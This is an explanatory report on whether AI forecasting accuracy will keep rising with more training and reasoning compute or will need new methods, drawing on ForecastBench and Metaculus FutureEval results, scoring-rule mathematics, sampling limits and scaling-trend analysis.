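# Will AI Forecasting Keep Improving with More Compute, or Does It Need New Reasoning Methods?

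## What the question means and how forecasting skill is measured

Large language models, which power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate how likely a future event is, for example whether a company will file for a stock-market listing before March or whether a swimming record will stand for another month. In 2024 they were clearly worse at this than skilled people. As of the second half of 2026, the best AI systems are about as good, at least on the public tests. People who follow the field disagree about what caused the improvement, and therefore about what would continue it. It may have come just from bigger models that reason for longer, in which case more of both may be enough. Or forecasting may now need other improvements, such as better ways of searching for news and combining forecasts, or training on how real events turned out.

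Whether more compute or new methods drive improvement matters most to anyone trying to predict the progress of AI forecasting. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. That October, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger sided with Cowen in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They extended a straight line through the scores of successive models, and it reached the human level in late 2026. That projection is reliable only if whatever has been raising the scores continues. Spending on chips gives a rough timetable if the cause is more compute, but if it is better methods, progress depends on new ideas, which may come from people without a data centre. The forecasting platform Metaculus reported in *FutureEval Spring Results* that seven of the top ten bot makers in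 its spring 2026 tournament were hobbyists.

### Scoring a probability

These systems do what is called judgmental forecasting. A question describes an event precisely enough that people can agree afterwards whether it happened, and the forecaster answers with a probability. One Metaculus question from that tournament was whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026, which it was. There is no long series of such designations to extrapolate from, so a forecaster has to read the news, look for roughly comparable cases and weigh them. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example, the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years.

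A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good, so researchers score forecasters over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Researchers average the score over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question gives an average of 0.25.

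Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero when f equals p.

Good scores require more than good calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Around 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve No, so someone who answered 30% to every one would be well calibrated and score 0.21, but their forecasts would not help anyone tell which events were more likely.

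A Brier average also depends on how hard the questions were. Metaculus gets around this by comparing forecasters on the same questions. Its head-to-head score for two forecasters is

100 × ln(own probability / rival's probability),

where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. If one forecaster said 0.80 and the other 0.70, and the answer was Yes, the bolder one gains 100 × ln(0.80/0.70), or 13.4 points. If the answer was No, the comparison is between 0.20 and 0.30, and the bolder one loses 40.5. So the extra confidence pays on average only if the true chance was above about 75%. Large errors cost far more here than under the Brier score, which can't exceed 1 on any question: a forecast of 0.99 against the same rival wins 35 points on a Yes and loses 340 on a No. For whole tournaments Metaculus uses the peer score, a comparison of each forecaster with all the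 others on the same questions. Higher is better and zero is average.

This takes time because the events have to happen first. Many researchers therefore prefer backtesting, which means testing a model on events that have already happened but that the model should not know about. Backtests are vulnerable to leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model anyway. Karger and colleagues point out that a model's knowledge cutoff is usually an estimate, and that later training can add newer facts. A search tool that misdates an article can also leak the outcome. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviewed several papers that reported models matching superforecasters (people selected for an outstanding forecasting record). It did not treat the results as conclusive, largely because of possible leakage.

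### ForecastBench and FutureEval

Two public tests avoid the problem by using only questions that nobody can answer yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of them, ForecastBench, which issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program writes half of them by filling templates from databases (will Summer McIntosh still hold the 400-metre individual medley record on October 28?), and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (will US health authorities report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 2026?). On the Baseline leaderboard, the model works alone, without tools or extra training. The Tournament leaderboard is open to any method, including web search and teams of models, and its entrants may also see the current market forecast on market questions. Some models copied that forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that the answers of OpenAI's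 GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt. Copying the market is sensible, but it is little evidence of the model's own skill.

By July 2026, several Tournament entries were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Those superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* to measuring improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline.

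Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) describes the three parts of its test of the same name. Metaculus runs the major models on one fixed prompt and ranks them. It holds open tournaments for outside developers, who may build their bots however they like. A team of forecasters selected by Metaculus, the Pros, also answers some of the same questions. Each fixed-prompt program, or baseline bot, typically gets a news summary, answers the same prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submits a combination of the five answers. The prompt has the model note the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes before giving a probability.

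In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, including some numeric and multiple-choice ones. The bots had an hour and a half to answer each question. Ten Pros forecast 99 of the same questions, with three days for each, and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the Pro team led by 0.26 points per question in the following season, a lead far too small to distinguish from a tie.

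The Baseline leaderboard and the baseline bots keep the method roughly constant while the models change, so rising scores there are due to the models. Bigger training runs may not be the cause, because a new model usually also differs from the last one in its data and in how long it reasons.

### Four meanings of "more compute"

Much of the argument goes wrong because "more compute" can refer to several things. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of general AI progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation used when the model answers, and the programs built around models. More computation can go into all four. In this report, the *compute view* is that larger training runs and more of today's step-by-step reasoning are enough to keep forecasting skill rising. The *methods view* is that further gains need different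 procedures when the model answers, or a different kind of training.

Larger training runs clearly belong to the compute view. A developer uses more arithmetic operations in training, mostly to have a bigger model predict more text, and doesn't need to know anything about forecasting to do this.

Longer chains of thought also count as more compute. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and many models now have a "reasoning effort" setting that controls its length. Turning the setting up costs money but requires no new idea. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus called extra reasoning "a mixed bag" for forecasting because OpenAI's o3 did worse on the high setting than on the regular one. In spring 2026, it tested eight models with more and less reasoning, and all eight did better with more.

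Reinforcement learning is harder to assign to either view. The developer sets a model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek's R1 came to reason at length through this kind of training. Doing more of it on mathematics or programming is part of current practice, so it can reasonably be counted under the compute view. In outcome-based training, the developer instead rewards a model according to how the events it forecast turned out. This also uses compute, but it fits the methods view better because it changes what the model learns from.

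Both sides also claim taking more samples or running more searches per question as part of their own approach. Hariri and colleagues, who study mathematics and general knowledge rather than forecasting, show why it's a mistake to count this and longer reasoning as a single budget. A model that extends one line of reasoning can recover from an early mistake only by revising that line. A model that answers many times gets a fresh start each time, but something then has to pick or combine the answers, and that step can also fail. Search over partial answers, which they treat as a separate category, differs from both because it drops weak lines of reasoning before they are finished.

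In forecasting, repeating the same procedure can reasonably be counted as more compute, and directing the work in a new way as a new method. Running one prompt fifty times instead of five and taking the median only adds compute. Agentic search, in which the model chooses each new query based on what it has already found, is a procedure that somebody had to design. So is most of a scaffold, the program around a model that directs its searches, prompts, repeated runs and final answer. The system from the company Cassi that led the ForecastBench Tournament in July 2026 breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for each, discards stale or irrelevant articles, collects forecasts from several models and has another model study their reasoning before it settles on a number. This system uses far more computation than a single prompt and also a different method, so its overall score can't show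 which of the two produced the result.

### Who holds which view

The compute view has gained ground largely because its doubters have repeatedly been proved wrong. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He suspected that they were the wrong tool, since they seemed poor at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge. Then models began to solve open problems in mathematics. In August, de Neufville (2026) abandoned his argument in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and wrote that models "continue to improve dramatically with increasing computation". The essay also suggests that human judgment might matter less than it seems to, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. A model can do in half an hour the analysis that would take de Neufville a week.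 For example, one agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single tournament question.

That agent is a purpose-built system belonging to Preseen, a forecasting company that de Neufville works with. The essay is good evidence that AI forecasters improved, but weaker evidence about which of the four kinds of computation caused the improvement.

The blogger Scott Alexander may have the better argument. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If that holds, general models will match today's gains from scaffolding in about six months, and users who can wait that long don't need a scaffold.

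The case for new methods, by contrast, assumes that the remaining errors differ from those already eliminated. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI", because it takes calibration, restraint and consistency across unusual kinds of question. Bastani and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, likewise warned that "the last mile might prove hardest", but they meant this as a caution about their trend line. Slower progress would not by itself show that new methods would speed it up. The original ForecastBench paper, by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, had come closer to making that argument when it suggested finding ways to update models continuously with current events. Some failings are practical ones that a larger training run would not fix. De Neufville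 notes, for example, that agents often can't read web pages that depend on JavaScript. De Neufville also lists overconfidence and missed connections, which either more compute or new methods could reduce.

Metaculus's analysts have reached different conclusions about how much the scaffolding around a model matters. After the early 2025 tournament, Wilson and Bash concluded that the underlying model mattered most and that prompts and infrastructure added marginal gains. Metaculus reached the same conclusion a quarter later, when a baseline bot running o3 came second out of 96. After the fall 2025 tournament, however, Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* reported that scaffolding made a much larger difference once everyone was using frontier models, the most capable available at the time. By spring 2026, Metaculus's *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* was advising developers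 to work on research features more than on reasoning features.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a tournament can show only the effects of differences between entrants. When some bots ran weak models and others ran strong ones, the choice of model largely determined the ranking. Once 34 of 39 surveyed developers used frontier models, the ranking had to depend on other parts of the bots. Neither result shows why the bots as a group improved.

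In fall 2025, Metaculus found that the five best scaffolded bots beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Frontier models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding was equivalent to about nine months of model progress. This supports the compute side if newer models erase that lead, or the methods side if scaffolding the newer models preserves it. The rankings slightly favor the methods side, since the best baseline bot fell from 2nd of 96 in mid-2025 to 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. However, most of the drop happened between mid-2025 and that fall, as 14th and 18th are both about a tenth of the way down their tables. The baseline bots were also at somewhat of a disadvantage in spring, because the best of them ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey were already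 using GPT-5.4.

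## What more reasoning can and cannot improve, in theory

A forecaster can score badly through poor judgment or through not knowing enough, and longer reasoning mainly helps with poor judgment. The formula for the expected Brier score shows how much each one worsens the score.

Let p* be the best probability anyone could give from the available evidence. In other words, among all questions where the evidence looks like this, p* is the share that turn out Yes. The earlier formula also holds with p* in place of the forecaster's own belief, so for a forecast f

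expected Brier score = p*(1 − p*) + (f − p*)².

*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives the same split for predictions of individual risk. The p*(1 − p*) part is the *remaining uncertainty*, which even a perfect reasoner would face with this evidence. The (f − p*)² part is the *judgment error*.

Suppose a parliament votes on a budget next week, and the news so far supports a 70% chance that it passes, but a model forecasts 85%. The model's expected Brier score is 0.21 + 0.0225, or 0.2325. Thinking longer about the same news can at best bring the forecast to 70%, which would lower the expected score by 0.0225, to 0.21.

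Now suppose a small party has just announced how it will vote, and the announcement moves the best probability to either 90% or 50%, with equal chance. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.09 or 0.25, which averages 0.17. Reading the announcement can therefore lower the expected Brier score by up to 0.04, nearly twice as much as perfect judgment about the old news could. This reduction equals the average squared change in the best probability (0.2²), and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that the same rule holds generally for the Brier score.

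The announcement helps the model only if the model changes its forecast in response. If it reads the announcement and stays at 85%, its judgment error rises to 0.0625 on average and the total is again 0.2325.

Different kinds of compute therefore affect different parts of the score. If we count everything the model remembers as evidence, a longer chain of thought without tools can reduce only the judgment error. A larger training run can also reduce the remaining uncertainty, because a model trained on more text may remember how this parliament voted on earlier budgets. With a search tool, longer reasoning can reduce that uncertainty too, because it may lead the model to look for the party's announcement and find it.

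In *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, Catt (2026) derives a similar split for the logarithmic score, the kind Metaculus's head-to-head comparison uses. One consequence, which Catt calls "complexity futility," is that no amount of computation can reduce the remaining uncertainty when the evidence is fixed. In one of Catt's examples, a monthly series is predictable one to four months ahead and again around a year ahead, but hardly at all in between. An outside indicator that tracks the series six to eight months ahead can fill that gap, but a better model can't.

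Some useful evidence never becomes text. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, recalls an investor call at the satellite company AST SpaceMobile in which a speaker let slip "Vulc-", the start of a rocket's name. The commenter says that no transcript included the slip and that the official news came a week later. A model with only the transcripts could not have learned of the slip, however long it reasoned.

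### Why repeated sampling levels off

A simple way to spend more compute on a question is to ask the model many times and average the answers. This reduces judgment error up to a point. Suppose the samples miss p* by b on average, their errors have variance s², and the errors of any two samples have correlation r. The variance of an average of k samples is then

[k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s²] / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k),

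and adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

Only the last piece shrinks as k grows. With b = 0.05, s = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the error is 0.0125 with one sample and 0.0080 with ten, and it stays above 0.0075 however many samples are used.

| Samples averaged | Error if r = 0.5 | Error if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.0085 | 0.0061 |
| 10 | 0.0080 | 0.0053 |
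| 50 | 0.0076 | 0.0047 |
| No limit | 0.0075 | 0.0045 |

Five samples get 80% of the possible gain, whatever the values of b, s and r. This fits the results in practice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports diminishing returns after a handful of forecasts and settles on ten. The gain also looks small relative to the whole score. If p* is 0.7, ten samples lower the expected Brier score by 2%, from 0.2225 to 0.2180.

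Averaging can't remove b because it is the same in every sample. *OptimismBench* (2026) found such a bias in all 16 models it tested. When the models had to infer a probability from a scenario, 14 leaned towards optimism and two, both from Anthropic, towards pessimism. When the scenario stated the base rate, they reported it correctly. Averaging fifty answers from an optimistic model would reduce the random variation but leave the estimate optimistic. Looking up a base rate might help more, and so might averaging the model's answers with those of a pessimistic model.

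The correlation r covers mistakes that all the samples share on a particular question, for example when every run trusts the same misleading article. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much of the error is shared in this way by giving Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, to teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. Errors common to all the copies made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6%. These results probably overstate the problem for the best forecasting systems, because the models were small and most of them had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which gave them little chance to reason their way to different conclusions.

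The table also suggests that a better method could help by lowering the correlation, since ten samples with a correlation of 0.2 beat any number with a correlation of 0.5. Developers can try this by giving each run different sources or a different starting assumption. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research on people, in which averaging a person's repeated guesses helped more if the person reconsidered from a different premise.

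Using models from different companies is another option, though their errors may be similar too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That number can't replace r in the formula if the errors are measured against the actual outcome, because an unlikely outcome makes every forecaster's error larger, even when their judgment errors are independent. With p* = 0.7, no bias and s = 0.1, two forecasters' errors against the outcome would have a correlation of about 0.95, even though r is zero.

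Agreement between samples can also be misleading. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them reduces random noise to 29% of a single evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. A scaffold that raises its confidence when samples agree closely could therefore do so without becoming much more accurate.

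### The missing checker

In mathematics, making many attempts at a proof can greatly improve a model's chance of success, because a proof-checking program can confirm a correct proof as soon as the model finds one. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500.

If a system makes 500 forecasts of the budget vote, one of them may be almost exactly p*, but nobody can tell which, so the system has to average them or guess. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments on Fermi problems, teams of model copies also had no way to pick out their good answers. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time. With 30 copies, at least one came that close on 57.3% of the problems, but their average did so on only 33.4%.

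Waiting for the vote doesn't do much to show which forecast is better either. If the budget has a 70% chance of passing, a forecast of 85% will still get a better Brier score than a forecast of 70% whenever it passes, which is 70% of the time. About 150 similar questions would be needed for the average difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores to reach twice its standard error.

A developer can replace the missing checker with another model that judges the candidate forecasts. But Hariri and colleagues note that a learned judge only approximates what the developer wants, and that a larger pool of candidates gives it more chances to choose an answer that scores well because of the judge's flaws. Such judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores. In forecasting, they could rate an elaborate story above a simple base rate, and extra samples might then make the result worse.

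How far this argument applies depends on how much of forecasting can't be checked. Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimates in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that over 80% of the work is research and reasoning about verifiable things in the present. When the company started building forecasters in 2023, he says, the usual cause of a bad forecast was a wrong picture of the current situation. A model can check whether a bill has left committee, what a source wrote, or whether its own probabilities add up. Schwarz has an interest in this estimate because he sells a system that does a lot of research. Still, the lack of a checker is mainly a problem for the final step from facts to a probability, and long searches can help with the work before that step.

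### What stronger models could change

Defenders of the compute view can reply that a forecaster doesn't need a way to check every answer if it has already learned good judgment. Experienced people rely partly on such judgment. Schwarz compares a superforecaster to a chess grandmaster who sees the right move without being able to explain it.

A model can learn this kind of judgment from resolved questions. One outcome is weak evidence, but thousands can reveal that the model is too optimistic about mergers, for example, or predicts ceasefires too readily. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on resolved questions and reduced its Brier score on unseen ones from 0.1861 to 0.1648. By the definitions used here, though, outcome-based training supports the methods view. Ordinary training may teach something similar, since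 news archives and history books contain many expectations followed by what actually happened, and that learning would support the compute view.

Stronger models may also reduce the errors that averaging leaves behind. In the earlier example, suppose a new model halves both b and s. The error of a single sample falls by three quarters, from 0.0125 to about 0.0031, which is less than half of the 0.0075 that unlimited sampling of the old model could reach. The limit on what repeated sampling can gain from a given model is therefore not evidence that larger training runs will stop helping.

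The formula doesn't establish whether larger training runs really halve b and s, so that has to be tested by experiment. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two studies from 2025 in which more capable models made more similar errors. If that continues, each new generation of models could forecast better individually but gain less from being averaged with rival models.

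### How much is left to predict

Both views assume that a good deal of error can still be removed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this for geopolitics. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the error is unavoidable and human performance "is essentially near that limit".

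Daniel Reeves mostly agrees with them about forecasting, although he expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather, partly because a 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets were only slightly better than polls or very simple statistical models at predicting American football, baseball and box-office takings. Reeves therefore expects AI forecasters to become slightly superhuman in the next couple of years, but not hugely so, except possibly in the case of a true superintelligence.

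Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten, giving about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will keep improving until they are far better than the best people. One of his objections is that sport is a bad guide because leagues try to keep it unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. The 2010 study had already tested this for football by repeating its analysis with only games between a winning team and a losing team. The markets' typical errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for a simple model based on win-loss records. But even a lopsided football game is between professionals, and many geopolitical questions are far more one-sided, such as Alexander's example of whether the US will bomb Canada next month.

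Alexander also compares how far forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50%. Prediction markets beat it by about 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, and Metaculus's Pros beat it by about 0.13 on their questions. He concludes that the Pros have removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports results would suggest is possible. This is somewhat too generous to the Pros. If about 70% of their questions resolve No, as on Metaculus's main feed, always answering 30% gains 0.04. That leaves 0.09 for knowledge of the questions, which is still more than twice the sports figure. The comparison shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict geopolitics much better than the Pros do.

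Alexander uses past improvements to estimate how much better AI could get, on a scale where GPT-4 is at 0, the Pros are at about 35 and perfect foresight is at 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56. If it improves by as much as Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, improved on earlier superforecasters, it reaches 65. An analogy with chess, where programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion, gives 85. If a prediction market put an event at 50% and the event then happened, forecasters at these three levels would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%.

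On questions the market puts at 50%, its Brier score is 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who gives an average of 54% to the eventual outcome has an expected score of 0.23. At 56% the expected score is 0.22, and at 62% it is 0.19. So even the 62% from the chess analogy leaves about three-quarters of the market's error.

The estimates are only as good as the analogies, and Alexander admits that some of the reference points are rough guesses. None of the three analogies measures how much information today's forecasters overlook, which is the point in dispute. Schwarz expects AI to find patterns that people can't see, but says that human superforecasters mostly disagree and consider their own work close to optimal. Both sides have a professional interest in the answer.

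There is surely a limit to how well chaotic systems can be predicted, but it could be just above the current level or very far from it. When a commenter argued that chaos limits people and AI alike, Alexander replied that nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but six-day forecasts are much better now than they were in 1990. Weather forecasting improved through better measurements as well as better models, so part of what once looked like chance was due to missing data. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues more generally that any claim about irreducible error depends on the information available.

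Alexander expects the trend in AI scores to give a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two. That works if AI forecasts keep improving well past the human level, but less well if they level off. For example, four successive models might have Brier scores of 0.150, 0.135, 0.128 and 0.125 on equally hard questions, where lower is better. The best achievable score from the available evidence might be 0.12, which would leave little room for improvement. Or it might be 0.08, in which case all four models are making the same mistakes and a better method could lower the score by another 0.045. The four scores fit both cases. If another system then reliably scored 0.11 from the same evidence, that would rule out a limit of 0.12, but years of failing to beat 0.12 would not prove that it was the limit.

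## Forecasting accuracy against training compute and over time

The simplest way to test whether larger training runs produce better forecasters is to plot models' scores against the compute that went into training them. Karger and colleagues did this with the first round of ForecastBench, in July 2024. On 200 questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public's had 0.121, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.122. The straight line that best fitted the models' scores was

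Brier score = 0.844 − 0.01213 × ln(training operations).

The line falls by 0.028 (0.01213 × ln 10) for each tenfold increase in training compute, and by 0.008 for each doubling. Karger and colleagues extended the line and found that it would reach the superforecasters' score at 6.49 × 10^26 operations, more than any developer had used at the time.

The projection was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 9.69 × 10^25 to 8.65 × 10^28, a nearly 900-fold range. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace it would take more than four years to cross the interval. The correlation was −0.67 with a p-value of 0.046, meaning that if compute and accuracy were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in twenty. These figures imply that the line was fitted to only about nine models, although the benchmark tested 17. With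 so few points, a single unusual model could have noticeably changed the line's slope or made the correlation statistically insignificant.

The best scores came from runs in which the prompt included the crowd's current forecast on market questions. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.136 instead of 0.122, and on the fitted line that difference corresponds to about three times as much training compute. The scores also correlated with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena (−0.68), where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, about as closely as they did with compute. Models that were better in general also forecast better, and larger models tended to be better, but the plot can't show that size was the reason.

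By February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 had used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, not far short of the projected level. The line predicts a score of 0.099 for a model trained with that much compute, almost as good as the superforecasters' 0.096. But in October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was still 0.020 points behind them. This suggests that the central estimate overstated how much compute alone would improve forecasts, though the result is well within the interval.

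### Scores by release date

Developers announce when they release a model but often keep its training compute secret, so later analyses plot scores against time. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year. The best score had fallen from 0.131 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds updated the projections in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They still projected that models would match superforecasters overall in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

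| Questions | Improvement per year, as of October 2025 | Parity date projected in October 2025 | Parity date projected in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.016 | November 2026 | November 2026 | Statistically level by July 2026 |
| Dataset | 0.020 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Level in May 2026 |
| Market | 0.015 | March 2026 | August 2026 | An AI system ahead in late June 2026 |

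The January projections were therefore good, if slightly too cautious. But a fitted line meeting the superforecasters' score is a stricter standard than being statistically level with them, and the October line mostly tracked a different kind of system from those that caught up. It relied largely on ForecastBench's own runs, in which a model gets a basic prompt and no news, whereas the leading systems of 2026 could search the web and combine several forecasts. The January update has the same problem when it illustrates a year of progress with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.117 and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.102. Grok could search the web and the social network X and run Python code, and xAI averaged eight of its forecasts, so some of the 0.015 improvement must come from the tools and the averaging.

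Scores from old leaderboards can't be combined into a trend, because a forecaster's score can change without any new forecasts. The superforecasters' score went from 0.081 in October 2025 to about 0.085 in January 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. In March, the Forecasting Research Institute switched to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Between April and August, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) attributes the fall to harder questions entering the pool that sets the scale.

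The Baseline leaderboard gives models no tools or market prices, so its scores better reflect the models' own forecasting ability. Its best scores on market questions improved by 0.036 points a year, more than twice the rate on the Tournament leaderboard. This is probably because a market price in the prompt helps weak models much more than strong ones. GPT-4.5, for example, got its good Tournament score on market questions largely by repeating the price, which an older model could also have done. Models that have to estimate the probability themselves have more room to improve, so progress is easier to see.

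Even on the Baseline leaderboard, scores depend on more than reasoning. A model without search has only the information in its training data, so a model whose data run closer to the forecast date has an advantage, regardless of how well it reasons.

This problem affects FutureEval's fixed-prompt bots less because they get a news summary. Metaculus has kept their prompt largely the same since 2024, apart from changes for numeric and multiple-choice questions. The best of these bots gained about 0.9 peer-score points a month, or 11 a year. Because peer scores are logarithmic, an 11-point gain means assigning the actual outcome a probability about 11% higher on average, such as 0.56 instead of 0.50. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten interpreted the FutureEval chart as showing that plain models were approaching Metaculus's Community Prediction, which combines all users' forecasts, but were still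 far below the Pros.

The two tests use different questions, prompts and scoring rules, and both show the models themselves improving a great deal. That improvement alone does not show that more compute caused it.

### Bigger training runs or better algorithms

The trend in accuracy over time reflects more training compute as well as better data, better model designs and more effective reinforcement learning. Researchers call the improvements other than compute algorithmic progress, and measure it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same ability a year later.

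Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If every model came from a different year with a different recipe, compute and quality would rise together and no statistical method could tell them apart. So they estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for the other models, and among those at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

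The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale in total. On the central estimate, slightly more than half of that progress would have happened even if training runs had stopped growing. But the estimate is very uncertain. The two older LLaMA families imply efficiency gains of four- or fivefold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Algorithms could account for anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths of the progress.

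The slope of the 2024 line probably includes some of the benefits of better algorithms, because larger models also tend to be newer. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the slope implies an improvement of 0.01213 × ln 5, or 0.020 points a year, which is slightly more than the 0.016 that ForecastBench later observed. This comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the observed improvement came from compute.

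If better algorithms make each operation six times as effective every year, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, and those 0.016 points come from a thirtyfold increase instead of a fivefold one. A tenfold increase in actual compute would then lower the Brier score by only 0.011, not 0.028. To close the 0.020-point gap of October 2025 with training compute alone, a developer would need about 70 times as much, compared with about five times on the 2024 line. The sixfold figure comes from benchmarks weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, so the right number for forecasting could be quite different. Still, a developer who relies on a slope that fits past data well can badly misjudge how much compute to buy.

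Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan adds that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. On the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

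The 2024 line predicts a score of 0.118 for a model trained with 10^26 operations, barely better than the general public's score. But models had overtaken the public by October 2025, and in November 2026 Alexander expected ChatGPT and Claude to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. If the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are close to that accurate, they are far better than the line predicts for their training compute.

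Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts, and larger training runs reliably lower it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's data in which capability rose without a lower loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and Anthropic did not run every model under the same settings, so small differences mean little.

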